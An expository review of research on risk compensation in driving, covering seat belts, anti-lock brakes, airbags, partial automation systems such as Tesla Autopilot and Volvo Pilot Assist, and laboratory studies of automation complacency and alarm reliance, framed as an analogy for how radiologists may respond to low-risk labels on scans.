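In one version of Cohen and Einav's analysis, deaths outside cars rose by about 9% under strict laws, which let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt. Cohen and Einav could not explain the rise, but it probably wasn't caused by drivers compensating for belts by taking less care. Weaker laws raised belt use half as much but left those deaths unchanged, and the rise under strict laws disappeared when Cohen and Einav used a different statistical form.

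### A small benefit is not always an offset

Seat belts have nonetheless saved fewer lives than officials expected. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal government estimated 5,536. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, find a similar gap across the research. Estimates of how much belts reduce deaths range from 40% to 60% in crash tests and studies of police crash reports, but are about 10% in studies of whole populations. They think the higher figures are inflated because they don't account for how people respond to belts and which people wear them. They add that a 2024 update of Cohen and Einav's work, with 22 more years of records, gave consistent results.

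Part of the gap comes from comparing different quantities. The crash tests show how much a belt reduces one person's risk of dying, while Cohen and Einav's 0.13% is the fall in deaths for each 1% rise in belt use. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk by 45% and half of people wear one, a 1% rise in use should reduce deaths by only about 0.29%, even if nobody drives differently.

The measured effect is still less than half of what one would expect. Much of the remaining gap could be due to who wears belts. Cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law, so the law mostly protects people who were unlikely to crash, and the most dangerous drivers stay unbelted. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans reports that the fall in deaths after belt laws matches expectations once researchers allow for this. Evans puts the offset for belt laws between 10% and −20%. A negative offset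 would mean that drivers took more care, perhaps because fastening the belt reminded them that they might crash.

Anyone who measures the effect of a low-risk label could make the same mistake. If a hospital gives the software to its best radiologists first, or to those with the easiest scans, its results will differ from the developer's forecast even if nobody reads any scan less carefully.

### Anti-lock brakes

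Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels turning when a driver brakes hard, so the car still steers and usually stops sooner. Drivers can feel the difference, so they should be more likely to compensate than with seat belts. A German researcher cited by Evans predicted that fitting anti-lock brakes to every car in the country would reduce severe crashes by 10% to 15%.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994) describes something close to a proper experiment at a Munich taxi company. Researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without anti-lock brakes to test Wilde's theory, which predicted that the brakes would not reduce accidents in the long run. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

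The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more crashes than the others, but the difference could be due to chance. Evans reports that some kinds of crash became rarer and others more common, and that drivers seemed to relax on snow and ice more than the brakes justified. The extra crashes were milder than the ones the brakes prevented, so the offset was about 100% for the number of crashes but lower for the harm.

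Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated. One was paying less attention because they felt safer, which looks more like complacency than a decision to trade safety for speed. Another was overestimating how much the brakes would help in certain conditions.

Random assignment is a strength of the taxi experiment. German insurers also found higher crash rates in cars with anti-lock brakes, but riskier drivers may have chosen to buy those cars. The experiment's weakness is that the expected benefit was small. Researchers need roughly 500 crashes in each group to tell a 12% fall from chance, and about 1,000 to be fairly sure of detecting it. A fleet too small to produce that many crashes could easily show no difference, even if the brakes worked as well as engineers hoped. Taxi drivers may also have more reason than most people to use better brakes to make quicker trips.

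American records show a similar change in the mix of crashes. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, compared cars with anti-lock brakes to similar cars without them, using data from three states and national records of fatal crashes. On wet roads, the cars with anti-lock brakes were in 24% fewer fatal multi-vehicle crashes and 14% fewer non-fatal ones. Fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 27%. An increase in single-vehicle crashes offset these gains.

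Drivers taking less care may explain part of that increase. Some probably did drive differently, since Winston and colleagues cite a report that taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes left smaller gaps to the vehicle in front. But people may also have trouble using the brakes. The British research organisation TRL found more accidents among women and older men who drove cars with anti-lock brakes, and suggests that many drivers could not get the benefit even when they knew about the system. Younger men tend to be physically stronger, which may be one reason for the difference. A driver who presses the pedal too gently in an emergency loses the benefit without having been careless, and crash totals don't distinguish this from taking less care.

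### Airbags

Winston and colleagues followed individual drivers to account for differences in who buys safer cars. They surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State, chosen so that about half had been in an accident, and matched their answers to accident records for 1992 to 1996. In those years, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes. Drivers who seemed safety-conscious were more likely to buy these cars. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, which Winston and colleagues interpreted as a sign that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

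The original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, which is too few to support that conclusion. The central estimate was that airbags made such accidents about 20% less likely, but the standard error was 25 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 69% reduction to a 29% increase.

Even the central estimate is hard to interpret. In a footnote, Winston and colleagues compare the 20% with an official forecast of up to 40%, which would make the offset 50%. But earlier in the paper they give 40% as the forecast for deaths and 20% for injuries. Measured against the injury forecast, the offset is zero. Drivers with airbags also had, if anything, fewer collisions, the opposite of what one would expect if they were driving more aggressively, though that difference was not significant either.

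### When Sweden changed sides

In September 1967 Sweden switched overnight from driving on the left to driving on the right. Swedes had 157 accidents on the first day, far fewer than usual, according to Popular Science. Officials had expected more crashes at first. Motor insurance claims fell by 40% and took about six weeks to return to normal. Road deaths fell from 1,313 in 1965 to 1,077 in 1967, although only the last third of 1967 came after the switch. The death rate returned to its earlier trend about a year and a half after the switch, according to Wilde, or two years after it, according to other accounts.

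If Wilde is right that drivers were extra careful until they got used to the change, this was risk compensation in the direction of safety. But the government also lowered speed limits and introduced other rules with the switch. Slower crashes kill fewer people, which may be why deaths stayed low long after insurance claims had returned to normal. If so, the extra caution lasted closer to six weeks than two years.

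### How large is the usual offset?

The most common estimate is that changes in behaviour offset less than half of the gain from a safety measure. People usually credit this figure to Vrolix's review, which concludes that such changes tend to shrink the gains from safety programmes but generally do not eliminate them. It is the best general estimate available, but it is rough because it covers very different measures. The offset seems to be close to zero for belt laws and is probably substantial for anti-lock brakes. The data from Washington State provide almost no information about the offset for airbags.

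Drivers can also give up most of a benefit when they feel it directly. Evans and a colleague had people sit in a stationary car on a private road and choose the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters could change how fast their car accelerated. Better acceleration gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, but they used up 0.37 seconds of it (74%) by accepting shorter gaps. Swedish drivers with studded tyres, which grip better, took a curve faster than drivers without them but kept a larger margin against skidding.

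### Why the long fall in deaths matters

Maheshri and Winston calculate that the American rate of car deaths fell by an average of 3% a year from 1920 to 2010 and has not improved since. Over 90 years, that compounds to a fall of about 94%. If drivers always returned to the same level of risk, better cars and roads could not have produced such a lasting fall.

Road deaths per head, the measure Wilde's defenders prefer, also fell by more than half in America between the 1960s and 2012. This could still fit the theory if the target level of risk fell by a similar amount, but nobody has measured the target, so there is little reason to believe it did.

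Partial compensation fits the same record. Suppose better cars, roads and medical care would have cut the death rate by 5% a year if people had not changed how they drove, but drivers offset two-fifths of that by driving less carefully. The rate would fall by 3% a year, the same as if the improvements were worth only 3% and drivers offset none of it. The long fall in deaths is good evidence that the offset was below 100%, but it can't show whether the offset was 40% or zero.

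### From car parts to labels

The "less than half" figure does not carry over to a low-risk label. A driver who relaxes a little usually keeps some of the physical protection of a belt or an airbag, but a label provides no such protection. The figure is also an average that includes parts drivers rarely notice, such as steering columns and stronger windscreens, so it probably understates how people respond to a label.

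A painted pedestrian crossing is a closer comparison, because paint gives no physical protection. Evans describes a five-year comparison of 400 painted crossings with 400 unpainted ones. Drivers hit 177 pedestrians at the painted crossings, killing 18, and 31 at the unpainted ones, killing 3. More people used the painted crossings, but each pedestrian was still about twice as likely to be hit there. Evans thinks the paint made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful to match, which would be an offset of well over 100%.

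The painted crossings were not chosen at random and may already have been more dangerous, which may explain some of the difference. The lines also gave pedestrians no reliable information about where it was safe to cross, whereas an accurate low-risk label does give people information about risk. People may therefore be justified in taking somewhat less care, and the time they save may help them find hazards elsewhere.

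## What drivers do when the car helps to drive

Several research teams have used cameras inside cars to watch people drive with partial automation. The cameras record directly how people drive, which researchers working from crash records have to infer. While a partially automated car holds its lane and no alarm sounds, the driver has some reason to believe that nothing needs attention, much as a radiologist does with a scan tagged "normal", although the car doesn't explicitly label the road ahead low-risk.

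Drivers could respond to the car's help by watching the road less, by driving more dangerously (for example, faster or when tired), or by using the system where its makers did not intend it to be used. Researchers know much more about how drivers watch the road than about the other two responses.

### A month with Pilot Assist

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran two trials in which volunteers used a borrowed car as their own for a month. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) describe the trial with 29 drivers around Boston. The drivers used Volvos with a partial automation system called Pilot Assist and were supposed to keep their hands on the wheel.

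Analysts reviewed the video of highway driving and marked every moment when a driver was handling a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or reaching for something. Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during the trial, so Reagan and colleagues split the drivers into early, middle and late groups. The table shows the share of driving time spent on these distractions.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
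|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| Middle (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| Late (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

The early and middle groups started out more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, and became less careful as they got used to it. The late group was distracted about a third of the time from the start.

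The often-repeated figure of "more than 30%" is therefore true only of the late group. IIHS's press release, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), does attribute it to that group, but also reports that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without. That was true in the last two weeks, but not over the whole month for the early and middle groups. When the percentages are weighted by hours driven, the early group was distracted for about 11% of its Pilot Assist time over the month and 14% of its time driving by hand. For the middle group, the figures were 11% and 12%.

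The later rise in those two groups is also based on very little driving. The middle group's 24.7% comes from ten people who used Pilot Assist for 0.6 hours in total, so it is about nine minutes of distraction, nearly all of it eating, grooming and the like. The early group's small gap in the last two weeks (18.8% against 16.8%) could be due to chance.

The late group provides much more data, nearly 26 hours with Pilot Assist, and its drivers were about twice as distracted with the system as without. But they differed from the other groups in several ways. The researchers had recruited people who drove a lot on highways and trained them with a talk that stressed the benefits of Pilot Assist, while the earlier groups had heard more about its limits. The late group also had the newest software, with more insistent reminders to hold the wheel. Nobody can tell from nine drivers which of these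 differences mattered. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest in the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, that people who spend many hours on roads where the system performs well may relax sooner.

"Distracted" also covers very different kinds of behaviour. Across all their highway driving, the late group spent 9% of the time holding a phone and only 0.5% tapping or typing on one. Someone can hold a phone and still look at the road. The average distraction in this group lasted 19 seconds with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks and 10 seconds by hand. At the trial's average speed, a car covers about 500 metres in 19 seconds, and the drivers may have looked up many times in that distance or not at all.

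### Learning when the reminder comes

In the other trial, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024, *Finding windows of opportunity*) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation before as they drove a 2020 Tesla with Autopilot for a month. At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by the force on the steering wheel. If there was too little force for a while, a small icon of two hands on a wheel appeared on the central screen, with a flashing blue light. If the driver did nothing for up to about 15 seconds, the car sounded one tone, then two, and finally a continuous tone while it slowed down and Autopilot became unavailable for the rest of the trip. Before that last stage, the driver could end the sequence by turning the wheel slightly.

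The 14 drivers set off 3,858 of these warnings in 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, or about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the silent first stage. Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage warnings rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while warnings that went past that stage fell from 4.2 to 1.5.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the drivers learned how long they could let go of the wheel before anything unpleasant happened. They waited for the icon, nudged the wheel and went back to what they had been doing. Other measurements fit this account. In the fourth week, drivers took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended than in the first. In the periods around first-stage reminders, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The share spent looking away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 points, as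 did the share spent doing something unrelated to driving.

The 26% rise in reminders probably understates how much more often drivers let go of the wheel. In the first week, drivers had at least one hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of the reminders, but weren't pushing hard enough for the sensor to detect it. By the fourth week that share was 43%. Reminders that began with both hands off must therefore have risen from roughly 50 per 1,000 miles to roughly 190.

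The reminders were meant to return drivers' attention to the road, but they also briefly drew some of it away. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder and 56% of the time during it, because they turned to the screen where the icon was.

Four drivers ignored the warnings until the sequence ended. This happened 16 times, 12 of them with the same driver. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them after two seconds.

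However, Mueller and colleagues analysed only the warnings and the ten seconds before and after each one, and did not compare the drivers' behaviour with how they drove by hand. The drivers clearly learned to satisfy the sensor with less effort, but the trial did not measure how much less they watched the road over a whole trip.

### Days without automation

In both trials drivers chose when to switch the system on, which makes comparisons with manual driving unreliable. A sensible driver may turn the system off and put the phone away in heavy traffic or snow, then turn the system on and pick the phone up on an empty road. Phone use and automation will then be correlated even if neither causes the other.

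Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, found a way to reduce this problem. ("Level 2" is the industry's term for partial automation.) They lent cars of five models to 30 commuters near Salt Lake City for six to eight weeks, and asked them not to use automation on one randomly chosen day each week. When the video was first coded, tape covered the part of the picture that showed whether automation was on.

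On ordinary days, drivers texted more, did more side tasks in total and looked more tired with automation on than when they had chosen to drive by hand, which is the usual finding. When driving with automation was compared with driving on the days without it, all of these differences shrank and could have been due to chance. The only clear difference left was that drivers listened to the radio more with automation on, which Cooper and colleagues do not consider much of a danger.

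Even this comparison probably makes automation look slightly worse than it is. When automation was available, people used it mostly on easy stretches, where they would have relaxed anyway, but on days without it they had to drive both easy and hard stretches by hand. Cooper and colleagues confirmed that drivers used automation less when traffic, weather or roadworks made driving harder.

The drivers also used their phones more over the weeks, whether automation was on or off. They may have been getting used to the car, or to the cameras. This could also explain part of the rise that IIHS and MIT saw over four weeks. In the Volvo trial, the late group also became more distracted when driving by hand in the last two weeks.

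These results don't prove that automation leaves attention unchanged. A trial with 30 drivers could easily miss a modest rise in texting, and the measured difference was in that direction. The coders recorded what drivers were doing, not where they were looking, so a driver who stared blankly at the dashboard would have counted as free of side tasks. The cars also gave more warnings as the weeks passed, as had happened with Autopilot. Together, the three trials suggest that some drivers do more side tasks when the car steers, and that comparisons with manual driving that drivers chose themselves exaggerate how much of this the automation causes.

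### A failure without a warning

Watching the road less matters only if drivers miss something as a result. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, tested whether they do, using a driving simulator in Munich. Each of 45 people made five 25-minute trips through a simulated city, a day or two apart, in a car that steered, braked for pedestrians and stopped at traffic lights. They could take their hands off the wheel, but cameras tracked their eyes, and warnings began if they looked away for five seconds straight or for ten seconds out of thirty.

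For 22 of the drivers, the car handled everything. The other 23 used a version that handed control back to them five times on each trip, for example at certain left turns or in heavy rain, with four seconds' warning.

Near the end of the fifth trip, the car drove past a 10 km/h sign and on towards a construction barrier 50 metres beyond it without slowing down. The display still showed the system as active and no alarm sounded, which amounted to a wrong low-risk label. An attentive driver had almost six seconds to react after reaching the sign.

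| | Car that never asked for help (22 drivers) | Car that asked for help (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Reacted only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 | 4 |
| Hit the barrier | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had never had to take over reacted more slowly than those who had. They also trusted the car more, with an average score of 3.54 out of 5 compared with 3.21. The difference in reaction time is barely statistically significant, and there were too few collisions and near-collisions to compare. But the pattern is what one would expect if people judge how much care a system needs by how often they have had to take over.

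Nkusi and colleagues attribute the late reactions to repeated use. The experiment can't establish that, because nobody met the barrier on a first trip or while driving by hand. Drivers looked away from the road for about 20% of the time on both the first and last trips, probably because the eye tracker allowed no more. Long glances away seemed to become a little more common, especially among drivers of the more reliable car, but Nkusi and colleagues did not test this statistically. Participants also had a tablet with a quiz and videos within reach, and were told to make the journey as comfortable as possible.

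People who own such cars describe a similar contrast, and say they supervise the less reliable system more closely. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users in 2022. Most had both Autopilot, which is meant for highways, and FSD Beta, an unfinished system for city streets that often made mistakes. Autopilot made driving less work according to 73 of them, but 25 said FSD Beta made it more work, because they had to be ready for an error at any moment. One driver put the attention needed at about 80% of normal for Autopilot and 200% for FSD Beta.

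### Speeding and other risks

Drivers who watch the road less do not necessarily drive more dangerously. In partially automated cars, adaptive cruise control sets the speed and the gap to the vehicle in front, so drivers have less opportunity to sacrifice safety to go faster. According to IIHS, people who use it follow at longer distances, tailgate less and change lanes less often. In the interviews, 15 Tesla users said that Autopilot had made them less aggressive. Some had previously received speeding tickets but no longer cared about getting past other cars.

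Systems that only warn leave the driver in charge of the speed, and in an Israeli analysis drivers seemed to compensate for the added safety by speeding more. In *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) compared the equipment of 2.6 million cars with all 132,901 speeding tickets that police recorded for them in 2018. They looked at alarms for drifting out of the lane, for getting too close to the car in front, and for nearby pedestrians and cyclists. After adjusting for the number of cars, the distance they covered and the type of car, they found that models with one of these alarms had about 11% to 14% more speeding tickets.

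People who buy well-equipped cars may have driven faster to begin with. Vertlib and colleagues had only totals for each of 6,318 car models, not data on individual drivers, so they used parking tickets to gauge how willing each model's drivers were to break rules. After accounting for these tickets, they found that the alarms were associated with more speeding only in models that also had many parking tickets. They conclude that drivers who are prone to violations respond to the alarms by speeding more.

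That claim goes beyond the data. A few drivers of a model may get most of its parking tickets while others do the speeding, and some models may spend more time in cities, where police hand out both kinds of ticket. The analysis did not adjust for engine power, the car's age, or the driver's age or income. Newer cars are more likely to have alarms and may also be more tempting to drive fast. Above all, Vertlib and colleagues did not observe anyone before and after getting an alarm. Using parking tickets to account for who buys such cars is reasonable but weak, and the result is more useful as a reason to follow individual drivers than as an estimate of an offset.

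An experiment that assigned alarms at random would be more informative. Drivers can also respond to an alarm by taking more care. In *Comparison of Experienced and Novice Drivers' Visual and Driving Behaviors* (2023), Navarro, Reynaud and colleagues had 38 people drive a simulator for about six hours over six weeks, half of them with an alarm that sounded when they closed in too fast on the car ahead. Drivers with the alarm had 2.5 near-collisions on average, compared with 7.05 for those without it. Navarro and colleagues suggest that drivers kept an extra margin to avoid setting off the alarm. But when a near-collision happened, drivers with the alarm were slower to brake. They may have been better at avoiding dangerous situations but worse at responding to them, which a single average for "care" would hide.

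In the interviews, some Tesla users said they relied on Autopilot when they were tired, and one said it came in handy after a few too many drinks. Measuring speed and following distance would not reveal this risk. The system has put dangerous drivers on the road if these people would otherwise have stayed at home or stopped for the night, but it may have protected them if they would have driven anyway.

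### Use where the system was not meant to work

Of the 103 people Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed, 48 said they had used Autopilot in conditions it was not designed for, such as city streets, roundabouts or roads without markings. Some hadn't known about these limits, while others were curious or had seen it work in such conditions before. Forty-six described taking their eyes off the road, and 21 described driving without their hands on the wheel, in some cases with a weight attached to it to defeat the sensor.

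These numbers don't show how common such behaviour is, because the interviewees came from online Tesla groups, 91% were men, and they had used Autopilot for more than two years on average. People also mentioned many of these habits in answer to open questions, so someone who didn't mention a habit may still have had it. The interviews are better evidence of how the behaviour develops. Many users described gradually relaxing as the car performed well on familiar roads. Some were already distracted drivers before they used Autopilot. One man who answered emails with Autopilot on said he used to read the *Wall Street Journal* on his phone while driving a Honda Civic.

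The Salt Lake City commuters appear more sensible than this, since they used automation less when conditions were bad. The two findings are compatible because those commuters were new to the technology, had just been trained and knew that a camera was watching them. Drivers who know less about a system's limits may misuse it without noticing. Vertlib and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which owners of cars with driver-assistance features knew little about what the features could do and relied on them too much. But this kind of survey measures what people believe, and can't show whether they stop looking over their shoulder before changing lanes.

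Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* article in which experts argue that driving systems can become more dangerous as they get better, because drivers grow complacent. It also recounts the crash of Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach who had used Tesla's system for years. Shanahan bent down to pick up a phone, mistakenly believing the system was on, and the car veered into oncoming traffic. Transport specialists surveyed for Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) ranked misuse of these systems among the greatest dangers on the road. Their ranking is informed opinion and is not based on a count of crashes.

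### Do more crashes follow?

No trial described here links drivers' loss of attention to a higher rate of real crashes, because the trials were far too small. The 14 Tesla drivers covered 12,161 miles in total with Autopilot, roughly what one American drives in a year. Reagan and colleagues note that federal investigators found inattention to be a major factor in several fatal crashes with partial automation, but investigators do not examine trips on which an inattentive driver came to no harm or the system prevented a crash.

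Insurance and crash records cover many more cars. *Does partial vehicle automation improve safety* (Adirondack Daily Enterprise, 2024) reports on two analyses of BMW and Nissan cars, one from 2021 by an affiliate of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that studies insurance claims, and a later one by IIHS. Automatic emergency braking and similar features made these cars safer, but partial automation added no further benefit.

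Nobody knows how much benefit to expect from partial automation, so this doesn't show that inattention cancelled all of that benefit. Emergency braking and lane-departure systems already prevent many of the crashes that partial automation could prevent, so there may have been little extra benefit for inattention to cancel.

A real effect could also be too diluted to show up in overall crash rates. In the Volvo trial, people drove by hand for more than three-fifths of their time on highways, and highways carry about a third of American traffic. If drivers use partial automation for 40% of their highway miles and nowhere else, it is on for about 13% of all miles. If it made those miles 20% more dangerous, or 20% safer, the overall crash rate would change by less than 3%, and by even less because highways are already safer than other roads.

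The newest crash figures, from 2026, are for a different technology: crash-avoidance features, most of which act only in an emergency. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* compares equipment packages on Mazdas built from 2015 to 2023 and finds that insurance claims fall further as carmakers add and improve these features. Some of them are much like the alarms in the Israeli analysis, so if drivers do speed up in response, they apparently don't speed up enough to cancel the benefit.

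Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) calculated in *Rise of the machines* that driverless Waymo taxis had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same areas and years. Those cars have no driver who must stay ready to take over, so the figure doesn't apply to systems that depend on one.

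## Laboratory experiments on watching automated systems

In a laboratory, researchers can choose when an automated system fails, how often it fails and what else people have to do at the time. Researchers who film drivers have to wait for the car to make a mistake, and they rarely know how closely the driver should have been watching when it did. Laboratory results are easier to interpret but more artificial, since many of the participants were students and a missed failure harmed nobody.

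### The standard experiment

A volunteer sits at a computer that shows a simplified cockpit. The volunteer uses a joystick to keep a drifting marker on target and also manages fuel levels. Meanwhile, an automated monitor checks a set of gauges. It detects most malfunctions but occasionally misses one, which the volunteer is supposed to notice. The researchers count how many of these missed malfunctions people catch.

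Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people tasks of this kind in four half-hour sessions. For some people, the automated monitor detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For the others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant monitor were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people with a variable one. Parasuraman and colleagues called this the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance.

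People with the changeable monitor may have done better because they kept seeing it get worse and never came to trust it. The monitor's reliability also matters. Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable. But even with a poor system, they caught fewer than people who did the job by hand.

The difference between steady and changeable monitors disappeared when watching the gauges was people's only task. They then caught failures very efficiently however reliable the monitor was. A few years earlier, American aviation researchers had people watch a simulated air traffic display for aircraft that might collide. The researchers expected people to be worse at spotting these conflicts when a computer that usually detected them had failed to, but the results did not support this. A low-risk label may therefore do a good deal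 of damage when people have other tasks, but little when they don't.

### Where the attention goes

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* explains these results mainly by people's tendency to focus their attention on the task they do themselves. It also concludes that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that teams as well as individuals are prone to it.

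Eye tracking supports the attention account. Merritt and colleagues describe several experiments in which people who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed what it was doing. When two teams moved that display to the centre of the screen, people still missed failures. Some of them were presumably looking at the gauges but thinking about the joystick.

Merritt and colleagues surveyed 475 people online about how often they would check various automated systems when they were busy. Attitudes to monitoring predicted the answers moderately well (a correlation of about 0.4 in size), but an older questionnaire that mostly measures trust in machines did not. The survey measured intentions, which should reveal only part of the problem if attention drifts without people noticing. A volunteer in a simulator might intend to check the gauges every few seconds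 and then forget.

### How often should anyone look?

Some researchers object to calling any of this complacency. *Complacency*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki, who wrote in 2000 that using the word blames the operator for what may be "the fault of poor systems design". A related objection is that even someone who divides their attention as well as possible will miss things.

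Suppose a malfunction stays visible for 10 seconds and a pilot glances at the gauges every 40 seconds. The pilot will catch about a quarter of the malfunctions that the automated monitor misses. To catch all of them, the pilot would have to look every 10 seconds, which adds 270 glances an hour. If the monitor misses one malfunction an hour, those extra glances catch, on average, three more malfunctions every four hours, but each glance takes the pilot's eyes off the flying. That could be worthwhile for an engine fire but not for a faulty cabin light. A researcher who counts only missed malfunctions will call a pilot who looks every 40 seconds complacent in both cases.

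*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* proposes a standard for how often people should check each task in a multi-task flight simulation. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, so researchers can compare how people divided their attention with the best way to divide it.

Data from earlier experiments gave mixed results. People with a steady, highly reliable monitor divided their attention less efficiently, as one would expect if they were complacent. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency as they got used to the monitor should have made them less efficient.

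According to the model, the best way to check is the same however reliable the monitor is. This is surprising, because a monitor that rarely fails would seem to need less watching. The model is a fair challenge to the complacency account, but using different costs in it could well lead to a different conclusion about the same people.

Aerossurance also describes a proposal by the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones to stop using the word "complacency" and ask whether people failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it. The distinction is useful because better information helps only people who misjudge the risk, and "complacency" covers both groups. British rail investigators listed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of the track-worker accidents and incidents they reviewed, and a term used that broadly explains little about any one case. However, the proposal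 does not account well for people who perceive a risk, do not accept it, and lose track of the gauges for a minute.

### Alarms and silence

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, separates two ways of depending on a warning system. *Compliance* means responding when the alarm goes off, and *reliance* means relaxing when it doesn't. If an aircraft has a warning light for carburettor ice, which can stop the engine, the pilot complies by acting when the light comes on and relies on it by not looking for signs of ice while it is off. Reliance is the laboratory counterpart of taking less care because of a low-risk label.

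It makes sense to respond faster to alarms when a larger share of them are real, and to relax more during silence when the false omission rate is lower. Extra false alarms should therefore make people slower to respond to alarms but no more watchful when the system is silent.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots flying a simulated drone. The students flew to a series of targets, searched the ground for small camouflaged objects, and watched gauges that showed ten system failures during the experiment. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm went off falsely three times and missed one failure, while a fourth group's went off falsely once and missed three. The researchers told the students whether their alarm was perfect and, if it wasn't,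 which kind of mistake to expect.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Time spent looking at the search window | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Hidden objects found in quiet periods | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| System failures caught in busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

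Students with the perfect alarm looked at the gauges less than half as much as those without one. This was sensible, since they knew the alarm never failed. They spent more time on the search window instead, but didn't find more objects there. In Skitka's flight simulation, the students with an aid also gave less attention to the gauges but did no better with the joystick.

Students whose alarm tended to miss failures watched the gauges even more than students who had no alarm. So people who know that a system's silence is unreliable can become more watchful than they would be on their own, and silence alone isn't enough to make people relax.

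The extra watching did not help them much. Every group caught every failure in quiet periods. When students were busy inspecting a target, those with the miss-prone alarm caught 58% of failures, compared with 92% for students without an alarm. The eye-tracking figures come only from quiet periods, so the students may have watched the gauges closely then but neglected them when busy. The percentages are rough because each group had about ten students and each student faced few failures, but the differences between the groups in busy periods are too large to put down to chance.

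The false alarms hurt performance mostly by reducing compliance, the students' readiness to respond when the alarm sounded. Busy students with the perfect alarm took 4.5 seconds to look at the gauges after it sounded, while those with frequent false alarms took 16 seconds and then spent longer checking that the failure was real.

But false alarms also seemed to reduce reliance, since students who got false alarms looked at the gauges about as much as students with no alarm. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this effect more precisely. In that study, 32 students steered with a joystick while checking a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. After practice, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a failure.

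One group's alarm sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 normal trials. Nothing was ever wrong when it was silent, so the students could have ignored the gauge at those times. But they steered worse during silence than students with a perfect alarm, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. Students whose alarm missed many failures, however, still responded to it as fast as students with a perfect alarm. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm immediately but may never notice a miss, so false alarms do more to damage their trust in the whole system.

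That miss-prone alarm sounded for only 8 of the 40 failures and never sounded when nothing had failed. As a result, 32 of the 72 silent trials (44%) contained a failure, and students accepted the silence in only 5% of the trials where it was wrong. By contrast, Lyell and colleagues' medical students missed most of the dangerous prescriptions that their alert system had failed to flag.

The difference is probably due in large part to what the students knew. Dixon and colleagues had told them that the alarm would miss failures, the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether they had been right, and they could learn from dozens of failures that the alarm had missed. A radiologist reading tagged scans gets almost no such warning, feedback or practice.

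### A green box before the image

Researchers in Tel Aviv and Berlin later tested how people rely on an explicit label rather than on a system's silence. They had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred images that appeared for two seconds. Before each image, students saw either a red box marked "target" or a green box marked "no target". For comparison, the students also did some rounds without boxes.

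For two of the groups, the green boxes were right 90% of the time, but the red boxes were right 95% of the time for one group and 75% for the other. When students correctly decided that an image had no target, a green box saved them 0.94 seconds in the group with the more accurate red boxes, but only 0.42 seconds in the other. In the group with the less accurate red boxes, a green box also made no clear difference to how ready students were to report a target.

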